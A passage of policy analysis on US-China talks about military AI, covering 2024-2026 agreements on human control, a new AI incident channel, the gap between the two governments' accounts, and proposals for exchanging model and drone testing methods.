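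The talks have so far produced general statements about human control. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the statement mattered partly because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject at all. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China raised AI when Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, found that no discussions had followed by May 2026.

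Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Lonergan notes that the new dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidents without limiting their weapons.

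Two sets of officials now deal with issues relevant to AI weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led on AI for the United States and prepared the September agreement with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The armed forces have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's summary of the meeting, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions misunderstanding and miscalculation, but not AI. Neither group has publicly agreed to address how AI weapons are tested. The civilian exchange might still affect the PLA indirectly,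 since its units have asked for commercial language models on their networks.

The latest agreement is the most relevant to weapons, but its terms are the least clear. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations. The difference is large because a commander who orders an attack and lets 80 drones choose their own targets has involved a human in the major operation, but not in each decision to fire.

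The Chinese account is even vaguer. In the Xinhua report on PLA Daily's website, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The report does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. An American minister's description of what Xi agreed to is weak evidence of what the PLA will require, and China could deny the military part without contradicting its own published account.

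Shared testing norms would be more useful than another statement about human control, if the two sides could agree on any. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, including on reliability failures, and delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. Some Chinese scholars have similar aims. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises, and worries that one country may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the nuclear statement with more detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for evaluating models, but warns that China would not accept frameworks that the United States had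 defined alone.

A good first subject might be how to test that a drone breaks off its attack when it loses contact with its operator. Both militaries have an interest in preventing a stray drone from starting a fight, and they could compare test methods without revealing how any particular drone performed. Jamming and adversarial samples would be much harder to discuss, because a good test of those weaknesses also shows how to exploit them. Neither side could check that the other was using the agreed methods. The commissioners of 2021 thought limits on AI weapons were technically impossible to verify at the time, and wanted research into ways for a country to show that a weapon works as intended without giving away its secrets.

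Such talks could also provide some evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. If China's concern is mainly for show, it has little reason to send engineers from the PLA's test centres, who might reveal something when answering detailed questions. It could send diplomats to repeat that humans must stay in control. Sending the engineers would therefore be modest evidence that the concern is sincere, though institutes that write test standards might be eager to attend for their own reasons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
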